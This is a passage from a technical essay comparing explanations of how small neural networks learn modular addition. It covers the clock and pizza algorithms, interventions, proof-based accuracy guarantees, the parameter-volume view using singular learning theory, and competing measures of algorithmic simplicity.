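Zhong and colleagues also ignore some differences between circuits, since they classify a circuit as a pizza by the distance factor in its logits. In a footnote to their proof that this factor must appear, they warn that a ReLU network can be symmetric overall but asymmetric in each region where it is linear. For example, |x| + |y| is symmetric, but it equals x − y when x is positive and y is negative. Their case for the factor therefore also depends on having observed it in trained networks. Both sides group different circuits under one name, but they disagree about how much difference to ignore.

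### Whether the abstract description is too loose

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem would unite clock and pizza only trivially if every network that adds correctly satisfied it. Parts of the account do look this loose. McCracken and colleagues' definition of an approximate coset allows a run of neighbours of any length, so even the whole circle of 59 numbers qualifies.

They also treat opposite results as support for the account, but if both results count as support, neither tests it. They call the networks' preference for exact cosets with modulus 66 strong evidence for the account. They then call the lack of that preference with modulus 91 strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

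But the account also predicts that the number of frequencies is proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, which would have been wrong if the counts had grown much faster. Some accurate networks don't fit this description, including the MLPs that use nearly all the available frequencies. A network can also add with a single frequency, although its margins are poor and McCracken and colleagues rarely found such a network.

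So the description has content, though not enough to show that clocks and pizzas are the same at a finer level.

### Intervening on internal quantities

In an intervention, we change one internal quantity, leave the rest of the network alone, and compare the effect with what each account predicts. We can intervene on the embeddings with circle isolation, and on the ReLU layer by replacing neurons' inputs with fitted waves.

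A more direct intervention on Model B would replace each head's attention weights with their averages over all 3,481 pairs. Attention would then only add the two tokens' vectors in fixed proportions. Accuracy should fall sharply if the network depends on products computed in attention, but most answers should stay correct if attention is only a weak nonlinearity.

A sharp fall would not be conclusive, because training fitted the later weights to the original attention output, and the change might disrupt them for some other reason. Removing only the a + b wave would be more precise. Researchers could remove it separately from the path into the neurons and from the direct path to the logits, which could also show how Model B avoids the pizza's weak pairs.

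A similar dispute about permutations shows how far to trust such tests. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, and doing two reorderings in a row gives another of the 120. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A toy model of universality*, concluded that networks trained to combine reorderings this way represent each one as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking group multiplication with cosets*, studied the same task and architecture and concluded that the networks use cosets, which here are sets such as all the reorderings that move the first object to third place. They supported this explanation with interventions.

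Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated those interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit and got results in the same direction as before. They concluded that an intervention can give strong evidence against an explanation but weaker evidence for it.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

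Wu and colleagues compared the explanations by turning them into computer programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy. Such a program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each input pair, find a lead that the right answer is certain to have in the idealised network.
3. Find the most by which differences between the real and idealised logits could reduce that lead.
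4. Count the pairs whose lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get these right.

A false explanation can't inflate the result. It produces an idealised network unlike the real one, so the possible reduction is large and few pairs pass. The program also has to be faster than running the real network on every pair, which would give its exact accuracy without any explanation. Exhaustive checking takes time proportional to the cube of the number of reorderings, while these programs take time proportional to its square.

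Wu and colleagues found that every network they examined had the weight patterns behind both earlier explanations. However, neither explanation said precisely how the neurons work together. They added that each neuron's weights come from a small set of vectors that the reorderings only swap among themselves. In the simplest case there are five vectors, and a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. They then tested 100 networks:

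| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not given |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average over networks with very different results. The program guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of them and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% departed from their explanation, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. The mean guarantee for the other 55% was 91.7%, so the failures often revealed real gaps in the explanation.

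A guarantee of 0% is still not strong evidence that an explanation is false. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a program, and the program may rely on stricter worst-case assumptions than necessary. Wu and colleagues say this may have happened with the coset explanation.

Their results also show that explanations need not be unique, since two accounts that had looked like rivals were both partly right about the same networks. Similarly, in modular addition, a constant-attention network can run the pizza algorithm, approximate an integral and follow the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem at the same time. Showing that Model B fits the approximate theorem therefore doesn't rule out that it is a clock.

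Researchers could write one program for the clock explanation and one for the pizza explanation, then run both on the same network. Yip and colleagues' guaranteed error bound already covers part of this work for constant attention, but a program for Model B would also have to bound the effect of attention weights that vary between pairs. If only the clock program gave a high guarantee faster than exhaustive checking, that would be strong evidence for the 2023 account of Model B. If both programs did, both explanations would be adequate, and by Wu and colleagues' standard, the one with the tighter guarantee or the shorter proof would be more complete.

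## The view that the larger volume of parameters wins

Many weight settings fit the training data, and some may be clocks while others are pizzas. According to the volume view, training tends to reach whichever kind takes up more of the space of possible weights. This would be true by definition if training drew weight settings at random until one fitted the data, because the chance of drawing a pizza would equal the pizzas' share of the settings that fit.

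The account began with whole functions, where a function is a network's complete table of answers. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that a random weight setting is exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one. This would help explain why networks with far more weights than training examples still generalise.

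In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training finds functions in proportion to these shares. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, uses a random batch of examples at each step. They estimated how often SGD produced each function, and compared this with the function's share of the weight settings that make no training errors. The two numbers correlated closely across several standard networks and datasets. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions, although it has some smaller effects. These could still matter for clock and pizza, which compute the same function.

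### Whether training samples by volume

The theoretical case for this view comes from Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at every step. If the noise is equally strong in all directions and the process runs long enough, it visits each region of weight space in proportion to its Bayesian probability, which rises with the region's volume and falls with its loss. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) points out that SGD would behave this way if the noise from its random batches were constant and equal in all directions.

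Real batch noise is stronger in steep directions. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, therefore think training probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian distribution. They endorse the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a region is proportional to its volume, even if training favours the wrong points inside it. This weaker claim is enough to predict whether a network learns clock or pizza if the two occupy different regions.

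But the networks in the phase diagram had no batch noise, because Zhong and colleagues used the whole training set at every step. In Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, full-batch training corresponds to a temperature of zero, at which the Langevin process no longer moves between regions. With the data and architecture fixed, the result then depends only on the starting weights.

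The relevant volume is then the share of starting points from which training leads to a clock. This can differ from the share of low-loss settings that are clocks, because many starting points can lead to a small set of low-loss settings. Scherlis and Belrose suggest directly measuring the share of starting points that lead to each outcome, which would give almost exactly its probability. For networks this small, the easy way to do this is to train many of them and count the outcomes, but that requires observing the very outcomes we want to predict.

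### From functions to mechanisms

Every network that answers all 3,481 pairs correctly computes the same function. The volume of parameters that compute it is therefore a single total for clocks, pizzas and networks without circles. Even an exact measurement of that total can't show which algorithm a network is more likely to learn.

To predict the algorithm, we have to split this volume by mechanism. Let V_clock be the share of weight settings that have a loss below some threshold and that a chosen test classifies as clocks, and define V_pizza in the same way. On this view, the odds that a network learns a clock rather than a pizza are V_clock to V_pizza. These odds depend on the loss threshold, the test, and the prior, which is the probability distribution over weights used to measure the shares. If networks form a continuum between the two types, moving the test's cut-off moves volume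 from one to the other.

Comparing outputs in more detail would avoid part of this problem. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of a trained network and those of a version with altered weights. If the outputs are logits, this loss separates an ideal clock from an ideal pizza, since only the pizza's logits shrink for distant inputs. If the outputs are probabilities, it hardly separates them, because both give the right answer a probability close to 1. Even logits aren't enough when a pizza network has clock-like logits, as Yip and colleagues' does.

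### Free energy and λ

Singular learning theory gives the account a mathematical form. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models, including neural networks, in which many weight settings compute the same function. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the theory's main quantity to the neighbourhood of a single solution.

Take all the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does this volume, and in the simplest case

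V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues illustrate it with two losses that each depend on two weights:

| Loss | λ | Volume when ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | Shrinks 100-fold |
| w₁²·w₂⁴ | 1/4 | Shrinks about 3-fold |

The second loss is much flatter near its minimum, so more of its volume remains under a strict limit on the loss. If the constants are similar, a lower λ means more volume at small ε.

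If the loss curved upwards in every direction, λ would be half the number of weights, or about 105,000 for the transformer with 210,000 weights. Networks usually have a lower λ because some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged. For example, part of an attention head depends only on the product of two matrices, so doubling one and halving the other has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore treat 2λ as an effective number of weights.

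To get from volume to probability, Bayesian inference gives each weight setting w a probability proportional to φ(w)·exp(−nL(w)). Here φ is the prior, n is the number of training examples and L(w) is the average loss per example. Adding up these values over a region gives the region's total, Z, and its free energy is F = −log Z. For large n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The term nL is the total loss over the training set at the best point in the region, so it penalises a poor fit. The term λ log n penalises a small volume. It has this form because a weight setting keeps most of its probability only if its total loss is within about 1 of the minimum, or equivalently if its average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such settings is about (1/n)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log n.

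The region with the lower free energy is more probable, and the odds between two regions are e raised to the difference in F.

### The odds for 2,785 training pairs

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, n was about 2,785, and the natural logarithm of 2,785 is 7.9. Differences in free energy are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, and translate into odds as follows:

| Difference between two kinds of solution | Nats | Factor in the odds |
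|---|---|---|
| One unit of λ | 7.9 | 2,785 |
| One effective weight (half a unit of λ) | 4.0 | 53 |
| Average loss lower by 0.001 | 2.8 | 16 |
| 3,654 copies instead of one | 8.2 | 3,654 |

The loss term hardly matters at the end of training. One of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues analyzed had an average loss of about 6 × 10⁻⁷, or less than 0.002 nats summed over the whole training set. If clocks and pizzas both reach losses this small, only volume can favor one over the other.

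The last row of the table comes from counting frequencies. Modulo 59, a network with three circles can choose its frequencies in 3,654 ways, the number of ways to choose 3 from 29. If each choice gives a separate region of the same size, the algorithm's total volume is 3,654 times that of one region. This factor changes the volume slightly more than a difference of one in λ would, so comparing λ alone could give the wrong answer.

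The number of ways to choose frequencies cancels if clocks and pizzas both use three circles, but not if one of them uses more. There are 118,755 ways to choose five frequencies, about 32 times as many as for three, so an algorithm with five circles would gain 3.5 nats over one with three. It would lose that advantage if its λ were more than 0.44 higher.

Reordering the 512 neurons also produces copies of a network, roughly e^2,686 of them. This factor cancels when we compare the two algorithms' volumes if every neuron is distinct in both kinds of network. If one algorithm leaves many neurons unused, swapping those produces nothing new, so that algorithm has fewer separate copies.

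The formula also leaves out the constant c, which becomes unimportant only as n grows without limit. Suppose two regions have the same λ and 1,000 effective weights each, but one is 1% wider in each direction. Its volume is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000, times as large, which is more than the effect of a whole unit of λ. With a training set of fixed size, a difference in λ is therefore a rough guide to a difference in volume, and when the difference in λ is small, the region with the lower λ could easily have the smaller volume.

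### Estimating λ by noisy sampling

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a network with 210,000 weights. Lau and colleagues instead estimate λ from how much the loss rises when noise moves the weights away from their trained values.

The procedure starts at the trained weights, w*. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards w* so that they stay nearby. After some initial steps, the program records the loss at each step and averages the results. The estimate is

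λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*)

For n = 2,785, the estimate λ̂ is 351 times the rise in average loss caused by the noise, so a rise of 0.1 gives about 35. Noise can damage a network in many ways if many of its weights matter, so that network's loss rises more and its λ̂ is higher.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, for which theory gives the exact λ, and found it accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also applied it to ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. People often think of these settings as restraining a network, so the result fits the account's prediction that training which generalises better ends in larger regions.

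Other checks have been less successful. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained small linear networks of rank r, whose theoretical λ is −0.5r² + 100r. The estimates closely fit −0.429r² + 87.342r plus a constant, a curve with the right shape but coefficients about 13% to 14% too small. For polynomials, the estimates also fell below the usual theoretical value, which Lakkapragada attributes to the limited range of inputs.

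The sampler's settings can matter much more than this. Cullen and colleagues estimated λ repeatedly for the same trained network, changing only the step size and the strength of the pull towards w*, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. Networks can therefore be meaningfully compared only if the settings stay the same, and even then the absolute values mean little.

The pull also determines which solutions the estimate covers. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains that the learning coefficient of an area equals the lowest local value in it. If a clock and a pizza lie close together and the pizza has the lower λ, an estimate over an area that includes both gives the pizza's λ, even when sampling starts from the clock. Classifying some of the sampled networks would show whether the sampler had moved from one algorithm to the other.

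Even the ranking of two solutions can change with the size of ε. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example with one weight, L(w) = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. With c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1, where the loss is 0.0002. At losses well above this, the w⁴ term dominates and λ is effectively 1/4, while at losses well below it, the c²w² term dominates and λ is 1/2. They recommend choosing a loss scale to suit the question instead of letting ε shrink to zero. Repeating the comparison of clock and pizza at several scales would be sensible.

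### Estimating volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself, which includes the constant that λ leaves out. Starting from a trained network, they choose a random direction in weight space and find how far they can move before the output probabilities change by more than a set amount, usually 0.01 nats on average. They repeat this in many directions. In N dimensions, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N, where r is the distance.

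The average is hard to estimate because r is raised to the power N. With N = 210,000, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^907 times as much to the average. A few extremely rare directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. Scherlis and Belrose say this usually makes the simple estimate millions of orders of magnitude too small.

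They reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. This takes little extra computation because Adam already stores information about how steep each direction is. The corrected method is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat a larger estimate as a better one, but they don't know how far even their best estimates are from the true volume.

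They also measure volume under the distribution used to initialize the weights, because ordinary volume can be infinite when some weights have no effect. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, for example, the weights attached to pixels that are always blank can take any value.

Their estimates roughly support the account. They trained one image classifier normally and another to fit the training data while doing badly on a separate set of images. The second generalised worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger than the first's for much of training, and fell below it only after about 30,000 steps, when the second classifier began to overfit. Volume also shrank during the training of Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimate the chance that a randomly drawn network would behave like the final model at about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

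They did not test modular addition. Their method could be applied to a clock network and a pizza network, but each estimate would cover only the region of parameter space around one trained network. Someone would still have to work out how many copies of each region there are, and the errors in the two estimates would cancel only if they were nearly equal.

### Measurements on modular addition

Researchers at a hackathon in October 2023 used Lau and colleagues' method on networks trained on modular addition. For networks that had generalised, λ̂ grew in proportion to the modulus p and was within a factor of two of the theoretical values. For networks trained on random tables of answers, which can only be memorised, λ̂ grew roughly with p². This makes sense because a memorising network has to store each answer separately, and the number of answers grows with p².

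These results are good evidence that λ can distinguish memorising from adding, but weaker evidence that it can distinguish between ways of adding. The researchers planned a further post on telling clocks from pizzas, but reported their λ estimates by modulus, network size and number of circles, without separating the two algorithms.

At the largest prime they tried, networks had between four and seven circles, but their λ̂ values differed by only about 10%. If extra circles don't increase λ, and each set of frequencies has its own region, volume would favour networks that use 14 or 15 of the 29 frequencies available modulo 59, because sets of those sizes are the most numerous, at 77.6 million each. The transformers that researchers have examined use far fewer frequencies. Either the regions for different sets overlap, so that counting sets overstates the volume, or something other than volume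 limits the number of circles.

Lakkapragada built on the hackathon project to test whether free energy predicts when a network generalises. He proposed that the time between memorising and generalising depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the two states, by analogy with the Arrhenius equation for the speed of chemical reactions. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53 with 40% of the pairs, and 168 of them grokked. When he plotted the logarithm of the delay against the change in free energy, the best-fitting line sloped in the direction he expected but explained little of the variation.

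This is weak support for the hypothesis. The paper's signs are inconsistent, because its formula would give a positive slope at a positive temperature, but it counts a negative slope as agreement. The Arrhenius equation also depends on the height of the barrier a reaction has to cross, which the difference between its start and end doesn't determine. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work. A second test, on 60 small networks called toy models of superposition, was inconclusive because the slope's sign depended on the method used to detect transitions.

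Cullen and colleagues separate two questions that this test combined. In their view, λ shows which of two solutions is preferable in Bayesian terms, while the details of optimisation determine when a network moves from one to the other. They studied networks with one hidden layer that squares its inputs, which makes some of the mathematics tractable. Their main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 neurons and 100 random seeds.

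The networks soon fitted the training data, and λ̂ rose to a peak. It then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs rose sharply, even though λ̂ uses only the training data and training accuracy barely changed. This fits the idea that networks move from a smaller memorising region to a larger generalising one. After accuracy had levelled off, λ̂ kept falling for a while, even though the average curvature of the loss began to rise, which alone would have suggested that the networks were moving to a smaller region.

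The theory in the same paper fits this story less well. For a solution that has learned the structure of the task, it gives λ = ½K(3p − 1), where K is the number of neurons. For a memorising solution it gives only a range:

| Solution, with p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | ½p(2p − 1) | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | ½pK | 27,136 |
| Generalising, generic case | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |

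On these numbers, the generalising solution has a much higher λ than the memorising one, whereas the account requires it to be lower. But the comparison isn't fair, because the memorising formula treats the hidden neurons' input weights as frozen and so counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also say that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons than it has, which would lower its λ. The network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 neurons for its λ to fall below the upper bound for memorising.

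They tested the generalising formula by showing that the final λ̂ grows in proportion to both p and K. The upper bound for memorising is also proportional to both, so this result is consistent with either formula. The slopes could distinguish the formulas, but they are unreliable because the estimates depend on the estimator's settings. The growth with width also differs from the hackathon result, in which networks with more than three times as many weights had only slightly higher λ̂.

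### No measured comparison of clock and pizza

Nobody appears to have published an estimate comparing the volumes of clock and pizza solutions, either through λ or directly. Existing work compares memorising solutions with generalising ones, which is easier because the two kinds differ so much.

A fair comparison would need clocks and pizzas from the same architecture, at an attention rate and width where both appear. Comparing Model A with Model B wouldn't be enough, because changing the attention rate changes the loss at every weight setting. Comparisons across architectures can mislead. On a task with sine waves, Lakkapragada found that a large network that memorised had a lower λ̂ than a simple model that generalised.

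Estimates of λ would also have to be very precise, because a difference of 0.28 units, or 2.2 nats, separates a 90% chance of a pizza from an even chance. If λ were only 100, the 10% variation between the hackathon runs would amount to 10 units, or a factor of about 10^34 in the odds. Averaging over many networks would reduce the random part of this error, but it wouldn't remove a bias that affects clocks and pizzas differently.

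## The view that the simpler algorithm wins

Solutions with more volume are often simpler, so researchers use λ as a measure of complexity. We can also compare the clock and the pizza directly, without measuring volume, and predict that training finds the simpler one. But "simpler" could mean easier operations, fewer circles, fewer dimensions, smaller weights or a shorter description, and these measures rank the two algorithms differently.

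### Operations

Zhong and colleagues suggested that networks without a built-in tendency towards multiplication may be more likely to learn the pizza algorithm, because it needs only absolute values, while the clock algorithm needs multiplication.

This argument makes simplicity relative to the architecture. Suppose that each neuron squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Two neurons then give an exact product, because

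xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

whereas no sum of squares gives an exact absolute value. Gromov used squaring neurons to write down weights that add modulo p without attention. Each neuron squares a wave in a plus a wave in b, which produces a wave in a + b and several unwanted waves. The neurons have random phases, so the unwanted waves mostly cancel when the network adds many neurons together. The same weights also work with ReLUs, but the network has to be wider to reach 100% accuracy.

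The task would be easier still if neurons output the sine of their input. A neuron that received wa + wb would output sin(w(a + b)), and a second neuron with a shifted input would output the cosine, so two neurons would replace the multiplication and the absolute values. For ReLU networks, *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) gives an explicit two-layer construction with 36p neurons, or 2,124 for p = 59.

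Attention in a transformer can multiply, but the attention rate α affects how easily it does so. The network scales its learned attention weights by α, so at α = 0.1 a clock needs ten times as much amplification elsewhere to get products of the same size. This fits the finding that pizzas appear at low attention rates. The scaling doesn't explain the effect of width, because eight ReLUs per circle are enough for a pizza in a network of any width.

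### Circles and dimensions

For an odd p, one circle is enough for either algorithm if the arithmetic is exact. The random-phase ReLU networks in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* also add correctly with any set of non-zero frequencies, even just one, if they have enough neurons. The number of circles therefore matters mainly for the margin. The clock is simpler by this measure, since three circles were enough for Model B but not for Model A.

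If we measure simplicity by counting dimensions, which algorithm is simpler depends on the stage of the computation. The pizza is simpler at first, because its neurons use only the disc's two coordinates, while the clock has to keep the torus's four until it multiplies. After that, the clock is simpler, because its result always lies on the circle and its angle alone describes it, while the pizza's result also varies in length and takes two numbers to describe.

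### What a weak pair costs

Any network can increase its margin by making its weights larger, so we have to compare how large each algorithm's weights must be to reach the same margin.

With one circle and p = 59, the clock gives the right answer a logit of 1 on every pair and the nearest wrong answer cos(2π/59), or about 0.9943, a margin of 0.0057. On the pizza's worst pairs, the distance factor |cos(29π/59)| ≈ 0.027 shrinks the right answer's logit to under 3% of the clock's and the margin to only 0.00015. The pizza would need logits about 38 times as large to match the clock's margin on those pairs.

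The logits can grow 38-fold with much less growth in the weights. On the path through the ReLU layer, the signal passes through at least four matrices: the embedding table, the two matrices around the ReLUs and the output matrix. If all four grew by a factor of about 2.5, the logits would grow 38-fold, and the sum of the squared weights, which a standard penalty on weight size measures, would grow about sixfold.

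More circles reduce this cost. The table applies the two formulas to circles of equal strength, using Model A's main frequencies for the row with three circles:

| Circles | Clock's margin | Pizza's margin on its worst pairs | Clock's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0057 | 0.00015 | 38 times |
| 3 (frequencies 17, 3 and 44) | 1.06 | 0.074 | 14 times |
| 29 (all frequencies) | 29.5 | 12.5 | 2.4 times |

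The pizza algorithm does worst on pairs of inputs that differ by 26 when it uses three circles. If it uses all 29 circles, the right answer gets the same score, 18.3, for every pair of different inputs, because changing a − b only redistributes the same distance factors among the circles. The algorithm can therefore make up for its weak pairs with larger weights, more circles or both.

According to the formulas, the pizza algorithm gets every pair right with these three circles. But Model A got 8.6% of pairs wrong when Zhong and colleagues reduced it to those circles. The three weakest differences (26, 10 and 2, in either direction) account for 10.2% of all pairs. The similar percentages suggest that small errors elsewhere in Model A outweighed the margin on pairs with these differences, but confirming this would require a list of the pairs it got wrong.

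Whether the worst pair should decide the comparison is also debatable. Averaged over all pairs, the distance factor on one circle is 0.64, so the pizza needs logits only 1.6 times as large. The worst pairs matter more late in training, because the loss on a pair falls roughly exponentially as its margin grows. Once most pairs have large margins, the few with small margins account for nearly all the remaining loss.

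### The margin-maximisation theorem

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, asked which network achieves the largest margin for its size. Their network has one layer of squaring neurons, with no attention and no embedding table. It gives each answer c the score

Σᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² · wᵢ(c)

where uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ are lists of p weights for neuron i. They measured the network's size by

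‖θ‖ = (Σᵢ ‖ωᵢ‖³)^(1/3)

where ‖ωᵢ‖ is the square root of the sum of neuron i's squared weights. This is called the L₂,₃ norm. The more familiar L₂ norm adds squares over the neurons instead of cubes.

They proved that with at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 232 for p = 59, the largest possible margin for a network of size 1 is

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

In every network that reaches this margin, each neuron uses a single frequency, its three lists of weights are cosine waves, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron.

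The proof begins with the lead that a single neuron gives the right answer, averaged over all pairs and all wrong answers. This average is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. If the total squared strength is fixed, the lead is largest when all of it is in one frequency. If that gives a lead of 1, splitting the squared strength evenly between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/√2)³, or about 0.71.

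The next step combines the neurons so that every pair has the same lead, which requires all the frequencies. For example, with all 29 waves at equal strength, the right answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. If one wave is missing, some wrong answers score closer to the right one.

Morwani and colleagues also built a network that fits the data without waves. It uses two neurons for each input pair and can store any table of answers, but it would need 6,962 neurons for p = 59, and its margin is smaller than the wave-based network's. Morwani and colleagues then trained networks with 500 squaring neurons on addition modulo 71, with a small L₂,₃ penalty. Their margin approached the theoretical maximum, and nearly every neuron used a single frequency.

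Morwani and colleagues did not compare the clock with the pizza, but their result has a consequence for the comparison. At the maximum, the right answer must lead by the same amount on every pair. If every squaring neuron had equal input phases, as in the pizza, the logits at each frequency would be proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b − c))

The lead would then be smaller for different inputs than for equal ones, so such a network can't reach the maximum. In this setting, a network with the largest margin has logits that, like the clock's, don't favour close inputs. But the network has no attention, so this doesn't show that training should favour the clock's use of attention.

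### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem describes the best possible solution as the penalty on weight size approaches zero, when the network trains on all p² pairs. Zhong and colleagues used 80% of the pairs and a weight decay of 2, which is not close to zero. Gradient descent also may not find the best solution. The theorem requires many neurons, so it does not cover a network with one neuron, as *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* points out.

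The most obvious mismatch is that trained transformers use only a handful of frequencies. The ReLU is probably not the reason, because Morwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer ReLU network with an ordinary L₂ penalty, and its neurons were spread almost evenly over all the frequencies. Most of these neurons each relied mainly on one frequency, which typically accounted for about 90% of the neuron's embedding weights.

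The extra layers are a more likely reason, since McCracken and colleagues' MLPs used nearly all the frequencies only when they had neither an embedding table nor a second hidden layer. The way weight size grows with depth may explain this.

Suppose doubling all the weights for one circle multiplies its logits by 2^ν. A circle of strength s then needs a sum of squared weights proportional to s^(2/ν). If we split a fixed total strength evenly over m circles, the sum of squared weights over all the circles grows as m^(1 − 2/ν). In a ReLU network with two matrices, ν = 2 and the exponent is zero, so splitting doesn't change the sum. With four matrices, ν = 4 and the sum grows as √m. Morwani and colleagues chose the L₂,₃ norm because their proof requires dividing strength freely among the neurons, which this norm allows.

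By the four-matrix rule, using the margins in the table above, a clock with three circles needs about half the squared weights of a clock with 29 to reach the same margin, while a pizza with three circles needs about a third more than a pizza with 29. If this measure guided training, pizzas should tend to use more circles than clocks. The evidence is against this, since the number of frequencies grows with the modulus in almost the same way under constant and ordinary attention. Either the pizzas have smaller margins, or the two kinds of transformer are more alike than the formulas suggest.

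McCracken and colleagues' logarithmic estimate of the number of frequencies suggests why a network might stop well short of the maximum margin. With that many frequencies, the total probability assigned to wrong answers already falls as an inverse power of the modulus, so adding more would reduce the training loss very little.

### Description length and compression

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute this length, but any compressed file gives an upper bound on it.

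We could compare the Kolmogorov complexity of the two formulas, but the result would depend on the programming language. The clock's program is shorter in a language with multiplication but no absolute value, and the pizza's could be shorter in the reverse case. Changing the language alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for programs this short, that constant could easily determine which one is shorter.

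We could instead describe the trained weights, but the length of that description depends on the encoding. Naming one of 29 frequencies takes about five bits, so an extra circle adds little to the description if the encoding includes a formula for waves. If the encoding lists the weights one by one, the same circle adds at least 118 numbers to the embedding table. Those numbers could also be stored at low precision. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that ReLU networks built from square waves, which take only two values, reach perfect accuracy as their width grows. The pizza might need more precision than the clock. If its weakest pairs tolerate only 1/38 as much error, each weight might need about five more bits.

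*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) compresses whole networks during training, after discarding unneeded precision, and uses the compressed file size as an upper bound on their complexity. It finds that complexity rises as networks memorise.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking: From Abstraction to Intelligence*, used a different estimate of complexity for networks trained on arithmetic modulo 97. They sorted each layer's weights into four levels and cut the resulting table into 4 × 4 blocks. They then estimated each distinct block's program length from how often very small programs produce its pattern. The network's complexity is the sum of these lengths, plus a small amount for repeated blocks.

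The main network was a 48-layer transformer. Its complexity stayed high while it memorised, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at step 100,000, when it had generalised. A two-layer transformer showed the same pattern. Complexity stayed high in a network trained on random answers, and shuffling the weights of a network that had generalised raised it almost to its starting level. Other measures, including entropy and several versions of matrix rank, fell at the same time as complexity.

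This is good evidence that the measures can distinguish memorising from generalising. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare clocks with pizzas, and their block measure is poorly suited to doing so. It could give two clocks different complexities simply because they use different frequencies. At frequency 1, neighbouring tokens have similar embeddings, so the blocks look regular. At frequency 17 modulo 59, neighbours are more than a quarter-turn apart, so the blocks look much less regular. Reordering the neurons could also change the measured complexity, even though the network would still compute the same thing.

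Measures based on rank avoid this problem, because reordering rows and columns doesn't affect them. But the rank of the embedding table mostly depends on the number of circles, so a clock and a pizza with the same circles would score about the same. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the matrices that compute the attention weights might differ in rank, because a pizza can leave them close to zero, whereas a clock has to use them. Which algorithm counts as simpler could then depend on which matrices we include.

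Zhang and colleagues also built a simplified model in which complexity can be calculated exactly. The model starts from products of a wave in a and a wave in b, and is penalized for each product it uses. The pizza's formula needs 59 times as many of these products as the clock's, because its distance factor combines all the available waves in a − b. By this measure the clock is far simpler, but only because the model starts with the multiplication already done. They present the model as a source of hypotheses and do not claim to have derived it from how transformers train.

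### Fixing the measure in advance

With so many measures available, someone could explain either outcome. They could say that a network learned the pizza algorithm because absolute values are simpler than products, or that it learned the clock algorithm because the clock has a larger margin. Neither explanation would be a prediction, because the person chose the measure after seeing the result.

To avoid choosing a measure of simplicity that fits the result, researchers could fix the measure before training. They would have to fix its details too, such as which layers count, how precise the weights must be and how much loss to allow. They would also need to test it on a set-up that nobody has run, such as a transformer with more attention heads, because the existing phase diagram could influence their choice.

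The phase diagram rules out any measure of simplicity based only on the two formulas. Such a measure ranks the algorithms the same way for every network, but at width 128 the outcome changes with the attention rate. A useful measure has to score each algorithm's simplicity within a particular architecture.

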